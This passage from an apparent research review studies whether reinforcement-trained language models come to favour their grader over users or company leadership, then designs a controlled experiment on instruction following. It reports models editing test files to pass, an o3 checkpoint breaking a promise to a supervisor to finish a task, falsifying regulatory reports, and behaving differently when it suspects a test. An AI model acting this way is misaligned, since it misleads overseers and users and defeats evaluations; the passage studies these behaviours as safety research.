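To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each meant to favour either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. Before any training on synthetic documents, they asked each version whom it served and tested whom it sided with in 54 new conflicts.

| Version built to favour | Named that party when asked (%) | Acted for that party in conflicts (%) |
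|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99 | 67 |
| Users | 82 | 72 |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94 | 70 |

On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified which party each of the three versions was built to favour. The version built to favour the grader favoured it over users by 81 points, measured by its use of comprehensions. On three longer tests, the measure still worked for the versions built to favour the grader and leadership, but the version built to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader.

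The researchers blame that version rather than the measure, partly because it had learned its role least well. The table only partly supports this reason, since that version was the least likely to name its intended party but acted for that party at least as often as the others. The researchers also point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that building the user version shifted the gap towards users on all four tests. A measure with a constant bias towards the grader would produce the same pattern, so a change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence than the gap's absolute size.

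### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints of the o3 run, from early to late. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and both directions of preference. The features were whether the code used comprehensions, whether it used single or double quotation marks, and which of two ways it handled errors. The researchers then ran each copy on 14 coding tests, with about 300 samples per test.

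On average across the tests, the grader's gap over each rival grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that each gap grew. The last column uses only samples in which the model's written reasoning correctly recalled what the documents said about a party's preference.

| Pair of parties | All samples | Correct recall only |
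|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users and leadership | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| Users and European law | 0.980 | 0.889 |
| Leadership and European law | 0.835 | 0.598 |

These probabilities measure how likely it is that a gap grew, not by how much. They also varied by test. On short Python problems, every grader gap almost certainly grew, but on ethical dilemmas involving coding, the grader's gap over users probably shrank (the probability that it grew was 0.171).

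The probabilities account for chance variation in the sampled answers, but not in the fine-tuning or the reinforcement learning. Each setting had one fine-tuned copy per direction, and all the checkpoints come from one run. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. This range understates the likely variation, because any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents.

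The flat gaps between the other parties are weaker evidence than they seem that the change is specific to the grader. Suppose a later checkpoint acts more on everything it has learned from the documents, which doubles every party's pull. With invented pulls of 1.0 for the grader, 0.3 for users and 0.25 for the leadership, the grader's gap over users would rise from 1.4 to 2.8, while the gap between users and leadership would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2. The change would look specific to the grader even though every pull had grown in the same proportion. Such a general effect should be easiest to see in the gap between users and European law, if the law has the weakest pull, and of the three control gaps this one was the most likely to have grown.

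The late checkpoint did mention the documents more often in its reasoning. In ten of the tests, the share of samples that mentioned them rose from roughly 1% to 11% among the longest fifth of reasoning texts. The column for correct recall is meant to control for this, but its filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of those ten tests. The column also can't rule out that the late checkpoint is more likely to act on what it recalls. The researchers propose a test in which the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, which is closer to coding than users or executives are, but they have not yet run it.

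### Promises and honesty

The same method can test behaviour that matters more than quotation marks. In one coding test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. New documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each rate based on about 300 samples.

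| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it was given any documents as it did when given documents saying that the grader rewards finishing. Nearly all the change came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, as one would expect if the model already treated finishing as what counted. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

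### Models trained to exploit their rewards

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained with outcome rewards on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in these models before and after that training. They used comprehensions on short Python problems and took about 1,000 samples for each rate.

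| Model | Average grader gap before → after | Gap over users before → after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 → 86 | 29 → 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 15 | 0 → 7 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not by itself explain why gpt-oss-120b also changed its coding style to suit the grader. Kimi K2.5 shifted less, which matches Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, so they may have had little effect on a model from another company. The gaps on the other tests and features were generally larger after the training. The clearest exceptions were Kimi K2.5's results on the test with the broken promise.

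Evidence from Anthropic's models covers only awareness of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader and still follow the user's instructions.

### From graders to ordinary instructions

The study included no base models. Even the early o3 checkpoint had already undergone some reinforcement learning, and gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 had been through post-training before Redwood began. The results therefore show that a grader gap can grow during reinforcement learning but leave open whether a model trained only on text would have one.

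These results also don't show that the models became more responsive to instructions in general. The late o3 checkpoint scored lower than the early one on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable constraints, even though beliefs about the grader gained influence on the model's coding style over the same run.

The most direct evidence on stated objectives comes from a version of the experiment in which Højmark and colleagues wrote the parties' preferences into the prompt, though they consider this version unreliable. Both checkpoints favoured the grader over each rival, wherever in the prompt the preferences appeared, but the late checkpoint did not favour it consistently more than the early one. With the preferences in the user's message, the grader's gap over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its gap over the leadership went from 50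 to 48. With the preferences in the system or developer message, both gaps were larger at the early checkpoint.

The researchers attribute this to growing suspicion of tests. Their transcripts show the late checkpoint reasoning more about what an evaluation might be looking for, though it rarely recognised the conflict as a test and then openly chose against the grader. The problem is clearer in GPT-5.5, whose grader gaps were 19 and 40 points with the preferences in the user's message, but −9 and −5 after the addition of one line that hinted at a hidden test. However, part of the case for preferring the document method is that it shows the increase in reward-seeking the researchers expected. The two methods may also measure different things, since a model can firmly believe something about graders and still give little weight to a sentence that claims to describe one.

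The prompts' effect also depended on an added instruction to think about each party's preferences. Without it, the o3 checkpoints often wrote the program without considering them. Stated preferences also mattered when they came from parties other than the grader. When the prompt gave OpenAI's leadership and users conflicting preferences, the early checkpoint favoured the leadership by 55 to 61 points, a gap at least as large as most of those involving the grader.

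A direct order mattered more than any of these preferences. When the researchers told the models that their only objective was to satisfy one named party, both checkpoints largely adopted that party's style, with most gaps at 90 points or more. This held even when satisfying the users meant going against the grader's stated preference, although the late checkpoint complied less fully in that case.

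## Experiments that would separate the explanations

All four explanations allow for a base model that seems to ignore an instruction and a trained model that obeys it, so another example of that pair would not help anyone choose between them. They disagree on narrower points:

- Does the base model already respond to what an instruction asks? The measurement view expects its answers to show this once the scoring is fair. The view that training brings out an existing ability expects to find it mainly in the probabilities of replies that the base model seldom writes.
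- Does the reward have to depend on the instruction? It does if reward teaches the model to read. If training only brings out an ability, any training that makes replies common should be enough.
- What happens when an instruction forbids a behaviour that training always rewarded? If the objective is in the weights, the behaviour should persist.
- Do rewards add anything to imitation of the same successful answers?
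- Does the improvement extend to kinds of instruction that never appeared in training?

A single study could test all five, provided that every trained model in it comes from the same base model.

### Four copies of one base model

The base model's pre-training text should contain as little instruction data as possible. The February 2024 version of OLMo-7B, which Hewitt and colleagues used for the same reason, is a good choice. Its training text is public, so researchers can search it for accidentally included requests with replies.

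The training prompts are everyday questions that suit either a list or continuous prose, such as how to clean a cast-iron pan. Each prompt ends with two scoring rules. The format rule is "A list earns one point" on half of the prompts and "Continuous prose earns one point" on the other half. The summary rule is always "A closing sentence that sums up the answer earns one point." Under the storage view, training could store the habit of adding a summary, which would earn the summary point on every prompt, but habit alone can't reliably earn the format point.

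The researchers then train four copies of the base model:

- For the matched copy, the grader rewards the format that the prompt names.
- The shuffled copy sees the same prompts, but a coin toss before each group of answers decides whether lists or prose will earn the format point.
- For the no-instruction copy, the researchers delete both rules from the prompt and keep the coin toss.
- The imitation copy learns by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the matched copy's answers that earned both points, with the rules in the prompt.

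All three reinforcement-learning runs give a point for a closing summary and nothing for text that isn't an answer, so these copies all practise replying. The copies should also use equal amounts of computing. The imitation copy's total should include the computing used to produce the answers it learns from, since leaving it out would make imitation appear to need less than it does. This copy fills a gap in earlier comparisons, where the imitated replies often came from a different and stronger model.

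GRPO can start only if the base model sometimes earns the reward. Using the same plain "Question" and "Answer" layout for every copy should help. If it doesn't, the researchers could first train the model on replies without instructions, but the starting checkpoint would then no longer be a base model.

After training, each copy and the base model answer new questions under five conditions. The prompt contains a format rule, the opposite format rule, filler of the same length, a paraphrase of the rule, or a type of rule that never appeared in training. One such new rule is "Addressing the reader as 'you' earns one point", which is tested against its opposite. Another set of prompts reverses the summary rule, so that a closing summary loses a point.

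Davidson and colleagues compared three kinds of filler: random tokens about as probable under the model as the real instruction, ordinary text of similar length and probability, and instructions for some other task. They point out that an instruction for another task still signals that there is a task. Ordinary text is therefore the better baseline for the effect of an extra line, while another task's instruction is the better baseline for the effect of a particular request.

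### The predicted patterns

The invented figures below show what a strong form of each view predicts. Every row except the last gives the opposite-instruction contrast in percentage points. Here, that contrast is how often the model writes a list when the rule favours lists minus how often it does when the rule favours prose. Under strict scoring, an output counts only if it stops and follows the expected layout. The rows for the trained copies use fair scoring.

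| Measurement | Training brings out the ability | Reward teaches reading | Training stores the objective | The gap is mostly measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, strict scoring | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Base model, fair scoring | 12 | 5 | 20 | 62 |
| Matched copy | 70 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| Shuffled copy | 62 | 6 | 8 | 62 |
| No-instruction copy | 60 | 6 | 8 | 62 |
| Imitation copy | 68 | 50 | 55 | 63 |
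| Matched copy, new type of rule | 60 | 45 | 8 | 60 |
| Matched copy, summaries written despite a penalty (%) | 30 | 20 | 95 | 30 |

If training only brings out an ability, the table's row for the shuffled copy should show it writing lists 62 points more often when the rule favours them, even though following the rule brought no extra reward. If reward teaches the model to read instructions, this difference stays at 6 points, about where the base model started. On the storage view, it falls from 20 points in the base model to 8 in the shuffled copy. On the measurement view, it is 62 points in the shuffled copy and also in the base model under fair scoring, so training has changed nothing.

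The row for the matched copy hardly separates the views, although most studies report a before-and-after comparison of that copy. Even the storage view allows a large contrast there, because no fixed habit could earn the format point. Unlike the view that reward teaches reading, the storage view predicts in the last two rows that the matched copy will fail on a new type of rule and keep writing summaries that lose points.

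Real results will probably fall between the columns. The study can still divide the gap among the explanations. If $C$ is the contrast, then

$$C_{\text{matched}} - C_{\text{strict}} = (C_{\text{matched}} - C_{\text{shuffled}}) + (C_{\text{shuffled}} - C_{\text{fair}}) + (C_{\text{fair}} - C_{\text{strict}}),$$

where $C_{\text{strict}}$ and $C_{\text{fair}}$ both belong to the base model. Suppose the four contrasts are 80 for the matched copy, 45 for the shuffled copy, and 20 and 4 for the base model under fair and strict scoring. Of the total gap of 76 points, 35 then come from the link between rule and reward, 25 from training that lacked the link, and 16 from scoring. A negative middle term would mean that training without the link had weakened the use of the rule.

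### Why the shuffled copy matters most

The shuffled copy trains on the same sentences as the matched copy, for the same number of steps, with points for the same two formats. But its sentences don't predict which format will be rewarded. A model that always follows the rule in the sentence gets the format point half the time, and so does a model that ignores it, so on average the reward doesn't push the model towards or away from using the rule.

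The shuffled copy therefore controls for several things, including familiarity with scoring rules, practice at stopping, and the drift towards existing habits that Shao and colleagues saw under random rewards. The no-instruction copy controls for less, because its training includes no scoring rules and the one in the test may be unfamiliar to it.

The closest published experiment has no such control. In *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) put the grader's scoring rules into the prompt during GRPO training. The tasks included logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The rules gave 2 points for a correct answer, deducted 1.5 for a wrong one, and added or deducted 1 point for the layout. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 51% of the puzzles after ordinary reinforcement learning and 63% after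 training with the rules in the prompt, although the test prompts contained no rules in either case.

In another version, the prompt reversed all the scores, so wrong answers appeared to earn the most, but the real grader still rewarded correct ones. After an unstable period, the model overtook the one trained without any rules. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest that it learned either to ignore the scores or to read them as reversed. The experiment can't show which, because fully reversed scores predict the reward as well as correct ones. The extra description of the answer layout may also have helped, regardless of the scores. If the scores were shuffled instead, they wouldn't predict the reward, so a model would have no reason to learn to follow or invert them.

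Shuffling also affects how long the weights keep changing. As the matched copy improves, more of its groups earn full marks on every answer, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. The shuffled copy keeps missing about half of the format points, so its weights keep changing. The researchers should therefore save checkpoints throughout both runs and compare the copies after equal numbers of mixed-reward groups, as well as after equal numbers of steps. They should also toss the coin again whenever a question returns, or the shuffled copy could memorise which format earns the points for each question.

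### A fair test for the base model

A scoring program designed around the trained copies' output may misjudge the base model's. The program should cut the base model's output where the answer ends and an invented new question begins, accept any recognisable list, whether it uses dashes, numbers or line breaks, and score every copy's output in the same way, without information about which copy wrote it.

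Worked examples help a base model to reply, but they can also teach it to follow scoring rules. The study therefore needs two sets of examples. The first contains questions and answers without scoring rules, with half the answers in lists and half in prose, so it shows only that an answer comes next. In the second, each example also includes a scoring rule that its answer follows. If the base model's contrast appears with the first set, a cue to reply was enough. If it appears only with the second, the model may have learned from the examples how answers relate to rules.

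If a base model succeeds when given plain examples, the result would fit both the measurement view and the view that training brings out an ability. The difference between the two views is then partly one of wording, since the examples can be described either as making the test fair or as bringing out the ability. Researchers should therefore report scores with a bare prompt separately from scores with examples.

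Sampling alone can also miss an influence on replies that the base model rarely writes. Response ranking can find it, but it depends on the length of the replies. A better version uses two answers to each question with the same content, one written as a list, $L$, and the other as prose, $P$. With $R_L$ and $R_P$ as the rules that favour each format, the contrast in log-probability is

$$D = \log \frac{p(L \mid R_L)}{p(P \mid R_L)} - \log \frac{p(L \mid R_P)}{p(P \mid R_P)}.$$

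Suppose the base model gives the list a log-probability of −120 under the list rule and −123 under the prose rule, and gives the prose −80 and −78.5. The prose is far more probable under both rules, perhaps because it is shorter. But $D$ = −40 − (−44.5) = 4.5, so switching from the prose rule to the list rule multiplies the odds of the list against the prose by about 90. The effect of length cancels because the same two answers are scored under both rules. People or an unrelated model should write the answers, since answers written by the matched copy would favour that copy.

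The study should report each copy's results both when it samples its answers and when it always takes the most probable token, because a base model can gain a lot from switching to the second method while a tuned model barely changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the sampling temperature merely to reduce noise, because this can change the average score. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across questions. The model scores 67% when it samples its answers and 75% when it always takes the more probable one. The study should also give contrasts in both log-odds and percentages, since a change in the overall rate of lists can by itself alter the percentage contrasts.

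### How many questions

Putting a scoring rule in the prompt can have a small effect. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also tested their models with and without the rules. The rules did not help the starting checkpoint. They improved the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 4%, even though its training prompts had never contained them. The four views all try to explain gaps of this kind, in which a trained model gains from a sentence in the prompt and its starting checkpoint doesn't. But the 4% seems to be a relative change, because the same comparison includes a 27% improvement that matches a rise from 51% to 65%. If so, the rules added only about 2 percentage points.

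Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that a comparison needs. In a simplified form it is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting and $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. A score of 0 or 1 that averages 50% has a variance of 0.25. With different questions in the two conditions the variances add up to 0.5, so a 2-point effect requires

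$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

questions in each condition.

Asking the same questions under both conditions reduces the number of questions needed, because a question that is hard under one rule is usually hard under the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this effect across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the variance of the paired difference was close to that of a single model's score, which halves $V$ to 0.25. Wang also found that when finished models were compared on MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from random variation in the sampled answers.

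If it is exactly half, then 0.05 of the 0.25 comes from the questions and 0.20 from the sampling. Averaging eight answers per question reduces the sampling part to 0.025 and $V$ to 0.075.

| Comparison | $V$ | Questions for a 2-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, different questions under each rule | 0.50 | 9,800 per rule |
| One copy, same questions under both rules | 0.25 | 4,900 |
| The same, with eight answers to each prompt | 0.075 | 1,500 |
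| Contrast of one copy minus contrast of another, same questions | 0.50 | 9,800 |
| The same, with eight answers to each prompt | 0.15 | 2,900 |

Averaging eight answers per question reduces the number of questions needed to 1,500 but takes more computing time, because each rule then requires 12,000 answers instead of 4,900. It is worth doing when good questions are scarce. These figures assume that two prompts given to one model behave like two models given one prompt, which a small pilot study should check. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had 700 test puzzles. With one answer to each, even a paired comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more.

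The last two rows of the table need twice as many questions as the corresponding rows for one copy because the difference between two contrasts contains the noise of both. That difference may also be smaller than either contrast. If the matched copy's contrast exceeds the shuffled copy's by 1 point instead of 2, the test needs about 39,000 questions instead of 9,800. The large differences in the table of predictions would take far fewer questions to detect, about 100 for a 20-point difference between contrasts.

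Larger samples matter most for claims that nothing changed. A small study would find no significant difference between a contrast of 6 points in the shuffled copy and 5 in the base model, but it would also miss a true change of 8 points. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as negligible, say 3 points in either direction, and claim no change only if the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method, called equivalence testing. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any detected difference must be a false alarm.

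Different wordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they don't count as extra questions, and the analysis has to resample whole questions with all their wordings. Miller found that ignoring such groups on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, made the standard error look a third of its true size. Getting the true standard error down to that size would take nine times as many passages. Because this study compares five models, it could fit one statistical model to all their results, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does, instead of running ten separate pairwise tests.

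### Repeated training runs

More questions give a more exact measurement of one trained copy, but they don't show whether a second run of the same recipe would give the same result. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the contrast between runs, and the researchers train $R$ copies of each kind, the standard error of the difference between two kinds is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{R} + \frac{V}{n}}.$$

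Hewitt and colleagues repeated their training on replies without instructions five times, and the win rates had standard deviations of 1.1 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.7 for OLMo-7B. If $\tau$, the standard deviation between runs, is 1.7 points, then comparing one run of each kind gives a difference with a standard error of at least 2.4 points, however many questions there are. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 12 runs of each kind, even with no noise from the questions. Three runs of each would probably be enough to detect a 20-point difference.

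Reinforcement learning may vary more than this. In the chest game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, most runs near the threshold learned either nothing or everything, so the average of such runs describes none of them. Researchers should therefore publish the result of every run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), drawing on work about random seeds by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, recommends Welch's t-test for comparing the averages. The test does not assume that both groups of runs vary equally, which is useful when comparing reinforcement learning with imitation.

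### Evidence from inside the models

If the base model's contrast is near zero, its outputs can't show whether the rule had no effect inside the model or had one that didn't reach the answer, but measurements inside the model might. The simplest is to measure the model's attention to the instruction. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned models distinguished the instruction from the rest of the prompt, and their replies depended on it throughout. Their attention heads also captured more word relations involving instruction verbs, such as "write" or "explain".

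Instructions do affect base models internally, however. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how much a model's attention to a sentence changes when an instruction precedes it. In the base model LLaMA, attention changed clearly, most of all in the early layers, but the change shrank in the deeper layers, which are closer to the output. In Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, the change grew in the deeper layers instead. Meaningless text in front of the sentence did not produce this pattern. The result fits the view that training brings out an existing ability, since the instruction already changes attention in the base model and tuning extends that effect into deeper layers. But the training was supervised, not reinforcement learning, and a change in attention does not necessarily change the answer.

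A second approach tests whether researchers can reproduce an instruction's effect by changing the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. They average the states under the list rule, subtract the average under the prose rule, and add the difference, called a direction, to the state while the model reads a question without any rule. If a direction taken from the base model makes that model write lists, the base model already represents the rule in a usable form. A direction from the matched copy that works in the base model is weaker evidence, because the base model might be able to use such a direction without being able to produce it from words. The transfers by Davidson and colleagues were of this second kind. They also found that the attention heads most important for instructions were several layers deeper in the base models than in the post-trained models,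 where they were at about the same depth as the heads most important for examples.

The third approach, activation patching, swaps internal states between prompts. The researchers run a model on a question with the prose rule, but replace its state at one place with the state from the same question with the list rule. If $m$ is the log-odds of a list, the patch score is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{prose}}}{m_{\text{list}} - m_{\text{prose}}}.$$

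If the log-odds are 2.0 under the list rule, −1.0 under the prose rule and 1.4 after the swap, the score is 0.8, so the swapped state carries most of the rule's effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep-learning theory, recommends checking such results on new prompts and swapping unrelated states as a control. A base model's log-odds might barely differ between the two rules. If they are 0.1 and 0.0, a meaningless shift of 0.05 gives a score of 0.5, so the raw changes have to appear beside the scores.

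Patching shows where a signal has an effect, but training may have stored the ability to produce that signal elsewhere. A component may matter only because it passes on what earlier layers computed. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead copies the weights of one attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, keeps the prompt the same, and measures how far the base model's state moves towards the tuned model's instruction direction. Early components supplied much of the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed it, and later components turned it into a reply. The tuned model came from supervised fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with weights from the matched copy and from the shuffled copy would show which weight changes depend on the link between rule and reward.

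In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) studied three small instruction-tuned models as they learned Tic-Tac-Toe through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. With a forced answer format, the starting checkpoints found the best move on 0.4% to 8.0% of boards, compared with 27% to 76% after training, so format explains little of that gain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers measured how cleanly the states in a middle layer separated boards by various properties. Separation by how far the game had progressed, which the model can read off the prompt, rose from 274 to 2,330 on their scale. Separation by strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, rose only from 82 to 194. They conclude that training changed which of these concepts dominated, without adding or removing information about them.

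This supports the idea that rewards make a model rely more on what is in the prompt. But whose turn it is and how full the board is are facts, not instructions, and the starting checkpoints had already been instruction-tuned. The separation scores also come from t-SNE, which reduces the states to a few dimensions for plotting and can distort the distances between them.

Nagar and Tan also found that a model encoded information without using it. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states distinguished impossible boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, yet the model chose moves the same way on both. Finding the scoring rule in a base model's internal states would therefore not prove that the rule affects its answers.

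Training methods remain difficult to compare. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, report that GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, changed models' internal connections more consistently than DPO did. But a larger internal change doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses instructions differently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that common tools for naming a model's internal features work on one model at a time, so they can't directly compare two. The four copies would help interpret any difference such tools find. A change that appears equally in the matched and shuffled copies can't come from the link between rule and reward, even if it seems closely related to the words of the rule.
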